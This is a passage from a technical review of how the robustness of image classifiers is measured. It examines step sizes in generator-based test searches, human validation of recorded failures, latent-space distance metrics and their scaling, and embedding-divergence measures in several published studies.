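To make the generators comparable, Maryam and colleagues scaled the starting step to each one. They generated 1,000 latent vectors and divided the range of the vectors' values by 10,000 for the low step and by 1,000 for the high step.

The step size matters more than any other choice in the design. The searches broke 715 of the 1,108 seeds at the low step and 1,104 at the high step. The low step mainly limits how far a search can move. If every iteration moved a latent value by δ in the same direction, 250 iterations would cover 2.5% of the range at the low step and 25% at the high step. Random changes partly cancel, so the usual distance is much shorter. Many of the MNIST seeds that survived the low step may have done so because the search couldn't move far enough, much as 10 PGD steps were too few to use the whole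 budget against logit pairing.

The doubling rule also makes the count depend on how often the search stalls. Four stalled iterations in a row multiply δ by 16, which takes a low-step search past the starting δ of a high-step one. The next improvement resets δ. A classifier that gives almost every picture a probability of nearly 1 might cause more stalls than a less confident one.

Dividing by the range doesn't make the steps equal in any useful sense, because the range depends only on the two most extreme values. If most of a generator's latent values lie between −1 and 1 but a few reach ±50, the range is 100. The high step, 0.1% of the range, is then 0.1, which is 5% of the interval that holds most of the values.

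The range also widens when it is computed from more values, even if their distribution stays the same. For standard normal latent values, the range is about 8.8 units across 1,000 vectors of 100 values and about 10.8 across 1,000 vectors of 16,384 values. The range also does not account for the number of latent values that a mutation changes at once.

The more basic problem is that the same fraction of the range may barely change one generator's pictures but transform another's. For the same MNIST classifier, the average count at the high step was 27, 63 or 107, depending on the generator.

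The seeds differ between generators too. On the teddy bear task, the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 seeds, and the search caused it to misclassify all 14 in an average of 1.36 iterations at the high step. Maryam and colleagues attribute this speed to the VAE's smooth latent space, in which small changes directly affect the picture. But the VAE also made poor ImageNet pictures. The classifier failed to recognise 86 of them and probably recognised many of the other 14 only by a narrow margin, so those seeds would have been close to an error before the search began.

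The diffusion model's guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, was 3.5 for making seeds and 1.4 for making mutated pictures. Pictures made with lower guidance may match their class less closely, so some may fail partly because of the lower setting. Rendering each unmutated seed again at 1.4 would show how many.

GIFTbench lets a tester upload a classifier, and it reports the share of seeds broken and the average iteration count. To rank classifiers fairly, a tester would need to use the same generator, settings and seeds for each one. If the seeds aren't fixed, each classifier's early mistakes determine which seeds it is tested on. GIFTbench also logs the iteration count for every image, so a tester can draw the survival curve instead of relying on the average.

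### When the picture itself has changed class

These searches don't guarantee that a picture keeps its correct label. A search can turn a 9 into a picture that anyone would call a 4, and if the classifier also labels it a 4, the algorithm records a failure. A search can also produce a smudge that isn't a digit at all.

Maryam and colleagues therefore showed the pictures to 364 people recruited online, two for each picture. The assessors chose the class they saw or said that the picture didn't belong to the task, and a picture counted as valid if both placed it in the task. The label was preserved if a valid picture still showed the seed's class. At the high step the results were:

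| Task | Generator | Failures recorded | Valid | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 |
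| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

About a third of the recorded failures (363 of 1,104) are confirmed classifier errors. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the paper's percentages are out of all recorded failures, which means that any picture the assessors disagreed on counts as not valid.

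On SVHN, the diffusion search was the fastest of the three, at 13 iterations, and the assessors confirmed 4 of its 95 failures. On MNIST at the low step, the diffusion model produced 44 failures and the GAN produced 8, but the assessors confirmed 6 errors for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger step harms validity or label preservation across all the generators. The diffusion model on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this finding, as its confirmed errors rose from 29 to 37 with the high step. On SVHN, however, the diffusion model's confirmed errors fell from 15 of 66 failures to 4 of 95, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Maryam and colleagues also report that diffusion models preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10 at the high step, but their table shows 37 against 5, a ratio of about 7.

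A false failure also makes the iteration count unreliable. The search stops at the first picture that the classifier assigns to another class. If that picture is really a 4, the search has ended without finding an error on a 9. A real error would take at least as many iterations as the recorded count, so the run is right-censored at its own stopping point rather than at 250. For the SVHN diffusion model, the restricted mean for confirmed errors could lie anywhere from 13 to almost 250. A Kaplan-Meier estimate from the individual runs might still be biased, because searches that drift towards another class are probably not a random sample.

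A cruder measure avoids this problem by dividing all the iterations spent by the number of confirmed errors:

| Task, high step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 173 | 253 | 194 |
| SVHN | 223 | 218 | 314 |
| CIFAR-10 | 190 | 356 | 33 |
| Teddy bear | 2 | 97 | 13 |
| Pizza | 4 | 108 | 15 |

On MNIST the diffusion model loses first place to the VAE, and on SVHN it falls from first to last. Its lead on CIFAR-10 grows. Some of these ratios are based on only four or five confirmed errors, so the rankings are uncertain, especially on SVHN. Still, the search effort needed to find a real error is clearly far above the published averages on the small-image datasets.

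Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) already use a similar measure of search effort in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. They count the seeds a tester must sample for each failure that people accept as valid. On MNIST, their search needed 504 seeds to find 11 such failures, or about 46 seeds per failure. They then tried truncation, which pulls a latent vector towards the average vector and so makes the image more typical. When they adapted the amount of truncation to each seed, the search found 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, or about 11 seeds per failure.

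More control over the direction of the search may also help. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) mix the seed's latent vector with one from the class that the classifier ranks second. They report higher validity than two earlier generators, one of them SINVAD, which produced mainly corrupted or invalid inputs in their tests.

The quality of the classifier affects validity too. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) cites an earlier human assessment in which failures were more often invalid for a good classifier than for a poor one. We would expect this if a good classifier goes wrong only after the image has stopped looking like a digit. A search that stops at the first changed label would then understate the effort needed to make the better classifier fail on a valid input,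 and two classifiers could get similar iteration counts even though only one of them makes real mistakes.

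## Distances in the latent space of one shared generator

A latent search can also measure how far it moved the vector. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) built a set of robustness metrics on this distance in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*. They wanted to test classifiers on pictures that could plausibly occur, which pixel attacks rarely produce. Their distances can be used to rank classifiers tested on the same generator, but not to compare results from different generators.

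### Noise that shrinks the starting vector

Each class has its own generator, so every picture from the "bedroom" generator should show a bedroom. A generator's input is a latent vector l of n independent standard normal values. The first step in testing a real photograph is to find the latent vector whose picture best matches it.

Adding noise to l would make it longer than the vectors the generator usually receives, and the picture might suffer. Their noise model therefore shrinks the result:

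$$l' = \frac{l + s\,u}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

Here u is a fresh standard normal vector and s is the noise level. Each component of l + su has variance 1 + s², so dividing by √(1 + s²) brings the variance back to 1. The noisy vector then has the same distribution as an ordinary latent vector, however large s is.

The same rule is equivalent to shrinking l and then adding normal noise with a standard deviation of s/√(1 + s²). At s = 0.5, l shrinks by 10.6% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. At s = 1, l shrinks by 29.3% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71.

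An attacker chooses the added vector Δ instead of drawing it at random. The limit on the attacker is how likely the noise model is to produce Δ, which depends only on its length:

$$\log p(\Delta) = c - \frac{1+s^2}{2s^2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The constant c depends on s and n. A shorter Δ always has a higher density, so a minimum density τ is the same as a maximum length:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\,(c-\log\tau)}{n\,(1+s^2)}}$$

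The left-hand side is the scaled norm, a relative distance with √n as its reference length.

### From one vector to an average

The local latent robustness of a vector is the smallest scaled norm of any Δ that, when added to the shrunk vector, makes the classifier wrong. If the classifier is already wrong at the shrunk vector, the distance is 0. The original definition uses densities, and its formula takes the largest threshold above which the classifier labels every picture correctly. This has no finite value, because no picture has a density above the peak, so every threshold higher than the peak meets the condition. The accompanying text describes the intended quantity, which is the highest density of any error.

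Buzhinsky and colleagues summarize the local values in two ways, both for randomly generated pictures and for reconstructions of real ones. Latent adversarial severity is the mean distance, and latent adversarial accuracy is the share of vectors whose distance exceeds a cutoff ρ. These are the latent versions of the average minimum distance and robust accuracy.

The search is a form of PGD that lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. To test a cutoff ρ, it starts at a random point within that distance and stops at the first error or after a fixed number of steps. To estimate the minimum distance, it starts from Δ = 0 with small steps and a loose distance limit of 2.5. Each restart lowers the limit to the shortest distance found so far. DeepFool was also tried, but it often diverged.

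As in pixel space, a distance found this way is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The search generally used 12 restarts, but for minimum distances on the two photograph datasets it used a single run with smaller steps, after a check showed that restarts made little difference.

### Five classifiers on each dataset

The three tasks were to classify MNIST digits, the gender labels of CelebA face photographs, and LSUN scenes as bedrooms or church exteriors. The digit generators had 64 latent values and the photograph generators had 511. For each task, Buzhinsky and colleagues trained five small networks of about 300,000 parameters each. The first was trained for only one epoch, the second with ordinary training, and the third with conventional augmentation, such as shifting and recolouring the images. The fourth was trained on images with visible random noise, which also makes a network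 more robust to pixel attacks, and the fifth with both noise and augmentation.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and the average distance to an error in pixel space and in latent space. Both distances are ℓ2 norms divided by the square root of the dimension. The latent distances are for reconstructed photographs at s = 0.5, with 600 images per classifier.

| Training | Faces: accuracy | Faces: pixel distance | Faces: latent distance | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: pixel distance | Scenes: latent distance |
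|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0794 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.1062 |
| Augmented | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.1037 |
| Noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0976 |
| Noise and augmented | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.1017 |

On faces, the noise-trained network had 3.5 times the pixel distance of the ordinary network but a slightly shorter latent distance. The rank correlation between latent distance and accuracy is 0.9 on both datasets, compared with 0.3 (faces) and 0.1 (scenes) for pixel distance.

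The digits don't fit this pattern. For them, latent distance has a rank correlation of 0 with accuracy and 0.6 with pixel distance. The digit perturbations were very large, with scaled norms above 0.3, and Buzhinsky and colleagues note that these perturbations reached parts of the latent space where the generators had not been trained.

Five networks per dataset is a small sample for any claim about correlation. The team later repeated the experiment with three networks for each kind of training. Latent robustness still rose with accuracy, but its relation to pixel robustness was inconclusive. The correlation was weakly positive for the mean distances and negative for the shares above the cutoff. It is safer to conclude that pixel robustness is a poor guide to latent robustness than that the two are unrelated.

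The mean distance and the share of vectors that withstand the attack can also rank the same networks differently. For generated scenes at s = 0.5, the one-epoch network had the shortest mean distance, at 0.0493, compared with 0.0588 for the noise-trained network. Yet 21.2% of its vectors withstood the attack at a cutoff of 0.1, compared with 5.2% for the noise-trained network. The one-epoch network's distances are probably more spread out, though the two metrics also used different searches.

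### Why accuracy should limit latent distance

Buzhinsky and colleagues' tentative explanation is that accuracy measures errors on random natural pictures, and latent robustness measures them on the worst natural pictures nearby. An earlier theorem makes the link between the two measures more exact.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, define latent robustness as the shortest Euclidean distance a latent vector must move to change the classifier's label. They don't shrink the vector or use a true label. Their main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal value is below x. If a region of latent space has probability Φ(a), the set of vectors within η of it has probability at least Φ(a + η). Equality holds when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

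It follows that no classifier can keep all its vectors far from a boundary. If no class takes up more than half the latent space, the share of vectors with a different label within distance η is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

At η = 2 this is 83%, and the dimension does not appear in the formula.

The inequality can also be applied to a generator that makes only one class. Let e be the classifier's error rate on its pictures, and let q be the value for which Φ(q) = 1 − e. The region of errors then has probability e, and the mean distance to it is at most

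$$q\,(1-e) + \frac{e^{-q^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

A higher error rate means a lower ceiling, because a larger region of errors must be close to more of the other vectors. For generated faces, dividing by √511 gives these ceilings if the two classes have equal error rates:

| Training | Accuracy on generated faces | Ceiling on mean distance | Measured at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 95.9% | 0.078 | 0.058 |
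| Ordinary | 98.2% | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| Augmented | 97.5% | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Noise | 97.1% | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| Noise and augmented | 94.9% | 0.073 | 0.056 |

The measured distances rank in the same order as the ceilings and are all 74–76% as large. The match is surprisingly close, given that the calculation ignores the shrinking of the vectors. It is looser on scenes, at 58–76%. On digits, the measured averages exceed the ceilings (0.30 against 0.25 for the one-epoch network). This could be because unequal error rates between digits or the shrinking raise the true ceiling, or because the search missed nearer errors.

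Fawzi and colleagues used a single generator with 100 latent values to make pictures of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They report the distance within which a quarter of the pictures change label, divided by the typical length of a latent vector. Adversarial training of a wide residual network raised this distance only from 0.0030 to 0.0036, while the equivalent distance in pixel space rose tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0020. The error rate also rose, from 3.9% to 16.0%, so the less accurate network had the longer latent distance here.

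That is consistent with the calculation for faces. When one generator makes every class, the ceiling on this measure depends on how much of the latent space each class occupies, because the measure counts every label change, including correct ones. For ten classes that occupy equal shares of the space, the ceiling is 0.016 for any classifier.

### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

The squares of n standard normal values add up to n on average, so a typical latent vector has a length of about √n and a scaled norm of about 1. A scaled distance of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a typical vector's length in any dimension. Other quantities change with the dimension, and the table compares them for 100 latent values and for 16,384, the number Stable Diffusion uses for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

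| | n = 100 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical vector | 10 | 128 |
| Euclidean length at a scaled distance of 0.1 | 1 | 12.8 |
| Scaled distance when one value moves by 1 | 0.1 | 0.0078 |
| Scaled distance within which at least 83% of vectors change label | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Density at a scaled distance of 0.1, relative to the peak (s = 1) | 0.37 | about 10⁻⁷¹ |

The fourth row applies the limit from Fawzi and colleagues, which is a Euclidean length of 2 in any dimension. On the scaled measure, even the best possible classifier therefore gets a lower score in a larger latent space. The last row matters because the noise model was the original reason for measuring length, and under that model equal scaled distances are equally likely only if n is the same.

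Scaling distances by √n works better for pixels than for latent values. If every pixel of an image becomes a block of four identical pixels, the Euclidean length of any change doubles, and so does √n. The relative distance stays the same, as it should. Latent values are independent of one another, so adding more of them is not like copying pixels.

Suppose a generator with 100 latent values gets 16,284 more that it ignores. It makes the same pictures with the same probabilities, and the nearest error is still one unit away, but the scaled distance falls from 0.1 to 0.0078. Real generators don't ignore most of their latent values, but many generators may respond weakly to some of them.

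### Equal distances and unequal pictures

How much a picture changes depends on the generator's Jacobian J, a table of numbers that give the change in each pixel value per unit change in each latent value. For a small Δ, the picture changes by about JΔ, and the length of that change is

$$\lVert J\Delta\rVert = \sqrt{\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta}$$

Suppose a generator has two latent values, and its picture changes by 10 units per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. Moving the first value by 0.1 changes the picture by 1, while moving the second by 0.1 changes it by only 0.1, even though both moves have the same scaled norm. A second generator could have different rates, and J also varies from one starting vector to another.

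Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator is smooth, which limits how much a picture can change over a given latent distance. A long latent move may still barely alter the picture, because smoothness sets no minimum change.

Their results suggest how much the rates can differ. They trained the same kind of GAN, with 100 latent values, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and also measured how far the image moved relative to the length of a typical image. For the ordinary networks, the image distance was about twice the latent distance on CIFAR-10 (0.0059 against 0.0030 for the wide residual network) and about five times on SVHN (0.031 against 0.0066 for ResNet-101). These ratios are rough because the distances are quartiles of separate searches. Both GANs had the same dimension, so √n could not have corrected the difference.

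Even within one generator, the same latent distance can change a picture by different amounts, depending on direction. On faces and scenes, Buzhinsky and colleagues found that the shortest latent perturbations that caused errors were no longer for noise-trained networks than for ordinary ones, yet they changed the pictures more. Noise training had evidently moved the errors to directions in which the picture changes faster. A tester who cares about visible change would therefore rank the noise-trained networks higher than one who measures latent distance.

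A more basic difficulty is that two generators can make the same pictures equally often but with different latent distances between them. For example, if a generator has two latent values, we can rotate every latent vector about the origin by 10 radians times its length. The rotated vectors are still standard normal, so a second generator that undoes the rotation and then applies the first generator makes the same pictures equally often. But two vectors that point the same way, with lengths 1.0 and 1.1, are 0.1 apart before the rotation and about 1.0 apart after it.

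*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) states the general condition that Euclidean latent distances are identifiable (fixed by the data) only if equivalent latent spaces differ only by translations, rotations or reflections of the whole space. The paper instead uses the pullback metric, which uses JᵀJ to measure how far the output moves along a path.

*Adapters as Data* (2026) shows a related problem with another relative distance. It studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model, in this case to generate a particular identity. It adds random noise either to the weights or to a latent vector that encodes them, and measures the noise in standard deviations of the space it is added to. At 0.75 standard deviations, the adapters perturbed in weight space had already collapsed, while those perturbed in latent space still produced clearly recognisable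 identities.

### Rankings that hold on one generator

If two classifiers are tested on the same generator, both distances are divided by the same √n, so scaling doesn't change which one is longer. The generator's distortions don't cancel in this way, but both classifiers face the same ones. The ranking is therefore valid, but only for which classifier is further from an error in this latent space.

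The starting vectors and the noise level must also match when distances are compared. For reconstructed faces at noise level s = 0.5, the noise-trained network had a longer mean distance than the augmented one, 0.0957 against 0.0914. At s = 1 the order reversed, 0.0837 against 0.0845, although this gap is too small to mean much. Buzhinsky and colleagues also saw visual artefacts in about half of the near-minimum face perturbations at s = 0.5, while the pictures were better at s = 1. Some of the shortest distances may therefore reflect flaws in the generator.

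Identical settings still don't guarantee an equally good search for every network. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that errors the search missed could have made their ranking of the networks wrong.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottleneck models with ordinary counterparts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then chooses a label from them. Each model and its counterpart had the same pretrained backbone and received the same pictures from one frozen generator. The researchers kept only pictures on which the two agreed before any change, so neither started with more errors.

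In one study, researchers added random noise to the generator's latent vectors, up to a fixed Euclidean length, and counted how often each of two models changed its label. On photographs of 200 bird species, the concept model changed its label more often than the other at every noise level, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler ten-class dataset, both models were almost unaffected. The noise may have been too small to reveal a difference there, since a length of 0.3, one of the values tested, is a scaled distance of only 0.03 in 100 dimensions. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a search.

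Zhang and colleagues also compute a certified radius, which gives a lower limit on latent distance where an attack gives an upper one. They classify many noisy copies of a latent vector and take the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the winning label can't change within

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

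where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.128. The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the original classifier, and R is again a length in one generator's latent space.

A public decoder could make shared-generator tests easier to repeat. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes an image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, keeps the encoder and decoder fixed, and searches the latent space for a vector whose decoded image fools a classifier. Evaluators who used that decoder with the same images and search settings could compare their latent distances directly. But the decoder isn't restricted to one class, so a long enough search could change what the image shows.

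### A common measure for different generators

Comparing results from two generators requires a measure that doesn't depend on either latent space, such as one computed on the images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) attack the decoder by searching for a small latent change that ruins the image. They measure the damage with SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS, which compares their internal features in a trained network and is closer to human perception.

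The latent spaces had 10 dimensions for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA. The largest attacks had lengths of 1, 1 and 2, respectively, or scaled distances of 0.32, 0.18 and 0.18. The image scores directly measure which attack changed its pictures most, which neither the raw nor the scaled distances show.

The same scores would work for a classifier's first error, though Lu and Chen did not test classifiers. An evaluator would start both generators from reconstructions of the same photographs and record the image distance between each reconstruction and the first misclassified picture. The evaluator would also need to check reconstruction quality separately, because a generator that blurs the photograph may start closer to an error, as the VAE's teddy bears probably did.

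Image distance doesn't show whether a picture has changed class, and a large change in brightness may matter less than a small change in shape. People can judge whether the label still applies. They did so for the genetic searches, where basing the starting steps on each generator's latent range had not made the iteration counts comparable. A ranking across generators would need to average image distances only over errors that people confirm.

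## Distances in each model's own representation

A tester can also edit an image without a generator and measure how far its vector moves in the classifier's own latent space. Two classifiers tested on the same generator at least share a scale for distance, but here each model has its own, so a displacement of 5 may be enormous in one model and trivial in another.

### Rescaling and shifting a layer

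Let h be the vector that comes out of one layer, and let the next layer compute z = Vh + a, where V holds its weights and a its bias. A developer can multiply h by a positive constant c and divide V by c:

$$\frac{V}{c}\,(c\,h) + a = Vh + a$$

In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, a developer can multiply one layer's weights and bias by a positive number c and divide the next layer's weights by c without changing the model's answer to any input. An edit that used to move the first layer's activation vector by Δ now moves it by cΔ. With c = 1,000, the absolute distance to an error is 1,000 times larger, although the model still fails on exactly the same images.

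Dividing by the length of the starting vector fixes this, since ‖cΔ‖/‖ch‖ = ‖Δ‖/‖h‖. DeepFool's relative distance is an earlier version of the same idea. It divides by the length of the image, so the result is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Two classifiers tested on the same photographs also divide by the same lengths, whereas two models' representations of the same input can differ in length.

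The relative distance fails under a different change. If the developer adds a constant vector v to h and corrects the next layer's bias, the predictions again stay the same:

$$V(h+v) + (a - Vv) = Vh + a$$

The displacement Δ stays the same too, because v cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, but the reference length changes. Suppose an edit moves h from (3, 4) to (3, 5). The distance is 1 and the starting length is 5, so the relative distance is 0.20. After a shift by (9, 12), the same edit moves the vector from (12, 16) to (12, 17). The distance is still 1, but the starting length is now 20, so the relative distance is 0.05.

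DeepFool's measure has the same weakness. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value, a common kind of preprocessing, makes every relative distance 2.2 times as large for an image whose pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

A published distance doesn't show whether two models ended up with similar scales. They may well have if they were trained alike, since training doesn't pick c and v at random.

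### DivergenceRadius

Some models fix the scale of their output vectors by dividing each one by its length. Vision foundation models, which are large networks that turn an image into a vector called an embedding, often do this. Other developers use the embeddings for tasks such as classification or estimating depth. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and blurring move these embeddings. The study does not search for the worst edit, so it has no attack and no step count.

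Their main metric is DivergenceRadius. For a model f, an image x and a type of edit P whose strength k ranges over a set K, it is the radius of the smallest ball that holds the embeddings of all the edited versions:

$$\min\; r \quad\text{such that some centre } q \text{ satisfies}\quad \lVert f(P(x,k)) - q\rVert_2 \le r \;\text{ for all } k \in K$$

The set K includes a setting that leaves the image unedited, so a radius of 0 means that the edits don't move the embedding. The maximum radius is 1 for vectors of length 1. When the radius r is below 1, the embeddings fit inside a cone with half-angle arcsin r, so a radius of 0.084 corresponds to 4.8 degrees.

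Liu and colleagues use the same images and edits for every model rather than setting a threshold above which a model counts as fragile. The edits cover nine ranges, such as JPEG quality from 30 to 70 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.10. They take five evenly spaced strengths from each range. For one model under JPEG compression, they checked that the radius had nearly stopped growing by the time they used five strengths.

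They tested four versions of OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and two of Meta's DINO v2, trained on 142 million images without captions. Some are vision transformers (ViT) and the others ResNets (RN). The table shows which model in each pair had the smaller average radius, across nine edits and three image collections:

| Pair | Parameters, millions | Smaller radius |
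|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and RN50 | 86 and 38 | ViT-B/16 throughout |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 and RN50×64 | 304 and 420 | ViT-L/14 throughout |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 86 and 304 | ViT-B/16 throughout |
| CLIP RN50 and RN50×64 | 38 and 420 | RN50, with a few exceptions on food photographs |
| DINO v2 ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14 | 304 and 1,136 | ViT-g/14 throughout |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINO v2 ViT-L/14 | 304 each | Depends on the edit |

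The transformers' lead over the ResNets is the best supported of these results. The transformer is the larger model in the first pair and the smaller one in the second, so size alone can't explain the lead in both.

Model size has opposite effects in the two families, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in training. When CLIP and DINO v2 models have the same size and architecture, which one has the smaller radius depends on the edit. On ImageNet photographs, DINO v2 had a smaller radius than CLIP under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but a larger one under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

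Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a metric based on cosine similarity. They took the lowest similarity between any two embeddings of the same image, subtracted it from 1 and halved the result. The findings were consistent, but the two metrics are too closely related for them to differ much. For vectors of length 1, the square root of the cosine metric is half the largest distance between two embeddings. The radius of the smallest enclosing ball is at least that half-distance and, by a theorem of geometry, less than 1.3 times as much for six points (the original and five edits). On any one image, the two metrics can therefore rank two models differently only if the models' radii are within about 30% of each other.

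The metrics differ in extreme cases. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart have a DivergenceRadius of 1, but score only 0.75 on the cosine metric. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius for this reason, though they acknowledge that none of their edits scattered the embeddings that widely.

The radius is better checked against mistakes, which it predicts quite well within one model. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. When CLIP ViT-L/14 classified ImageNet images this way, the average radius had a correlation of 0.92 with the accuracy lost across the nine edits. For a linear classifier on top of DINO v2 ViT-g/14, the correlation was 0.89. CLIP's radius was largest under defocus blur, even though glass blur lowered accuracy more (9.4 points, compared with 8.3).

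These correlations don't show that a radius of 0.1 does the same damage in CLIP as in DINO v2. If images of different classes are typically 20 degrees apart in one model and 80 degrees apart in another, an edit that moves an embedding by 5 degrees covers a quarter of that distance in the first model but only a sixteenth in the second. Liu and colleagues call the six models generally non-robust, but whether 4.8 degrees is a large change depends on this spacing.

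Their attempt to improve CLIP shows that a small radius can be misleading. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14 to keep the embedding of a JPEG-compressed image close to that of the original. When that was the only goal, the average radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. A model that gives every image the same embedding would meet this goal perfectly. When they also trained the model to stay close to its old embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%, slightly below the 68.4% it had before fine-tuning.

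### Galaxies that move further before they change class

Astronomers have used raw distances to argue that a training method makes a classifier more robust. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort simulated galaxy images into spirals, ellipticals and mergers. The training images imitated ten years of telescope observation, so they had little noise. For domain adaptation, the researchers also used noisier, unlabelled images imitating one year of observation, and added a loss term that penalised differences between the two sets' distributions of latent vectors.

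They then changed a single pixel in each of 150 test images, as a stand-in for detector faults and cosmic rays. An evolutionary search chose the pixel, with a cap of 80 iterations. The researchers measured how far each successful change moved the image's latent vector, which had 256 values, and did the same for the noisier version of each image. The first two columns of figures give their mean distances, and the last divides one by the other:

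| Network and training | One pixel | Noise | One pixel ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 16.8 | 20.2 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18, domain adaptation | 38.1 | 29.7 | 1.28 |
| Small network, ordinary | 3.1 | 6.7 | 0.46 |
| Small network, domain adaptation | 4.1 | 8.3 | 0.49 |

Ćiprijanović and colleagues conclude that domain adaptation moved the wrong classes further away, by a factor of about 2.3 for ResNet18 and 1.3 for the small network. They didn't divide the distances by the scale of the latent vectors, which probably changed. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, was ten times as strong in ordinary training as in training with domain adaptation. Domain adaptation also let ResNet18 train for longer before it overfitted. Both differences could leave the adapted network with larger weights and longer latent vectors.

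The ratio in the last column is a partial check, because any uniform rescaling cancels out. It rises by a factor of 1.54 for ResNet18, so a good part of the increase remains, but by only 1.07 for the small network, where most of the reported gain disappears. However, the noise distance is a poor reference length, because domain adaptation is designed to change where the network places noisy images. It would be better to divide by the typical distance between clean images in the same network.

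The choice of images raises two more doubts. First, the researchers kept only the images that the attack flipped under both kinds of training, which for ResNet18 were 136 of the 150. The 14 they left out are censored runs, and if these were the hardest to flip, the averages understate the distances. Second, the ordinary ResNet18 was right on only 72% of low-noise test images, so about 108 of 150 randomly chosen images should have started out correct. Since the attack flipped 136, some of the distances probably don't run from a right answer to a wrong one.

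Ćiprijanović and colleagues gave the small network and ResNet18 the same latent dimension, but they warn that distances in the two still aren't directly comparable because each network builds a different latent space. They are right, and the warning applies just as much to two trainings of the same network, which is the comparison they rely on.

Domain adaptation did improve ResNet18's accuracy, which can be measured without latent distances. Accuracy rose from 43% to 66% on noisy images and from 72% to 82% on clean ones.

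### A displacement a thousand times smaller

The most striking latent distance comes from novelty detection, where a model learns from examples of one class and must flag anything else. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) studies autoencoders, which rebuild an image from its latent vector. An autoencoder trained only on the digit 8 should rebuild other digits badly, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt image marks the input as novel. The attacker tries to increase this difference for familiar images and reduce it for novel ones.

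Lo and colleagues' defence, PrincipaLS, removes most of the information from the latent vector. It keeps one learned direction across the channels and eight components across the positions in the image, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these. They report that PGD moved the latent vectors of a model defended with PrincipaLS three orders of magnitude less than those of models with other defences.

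The reported distances are raw ℓ2 distances, with no control for scale. PrincipaLS also replaces the encoder's last activation with a sigmoid, which limits every value to between 0 and 1, while the standard encoder ends in a ReLU, which has no upper limit. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, and it is about 0.001 or less where the output is within 0.001 of either end. If most latent values were that close to 0 or 1, the sigmoid alone could account for the thousandfold difference in distance.

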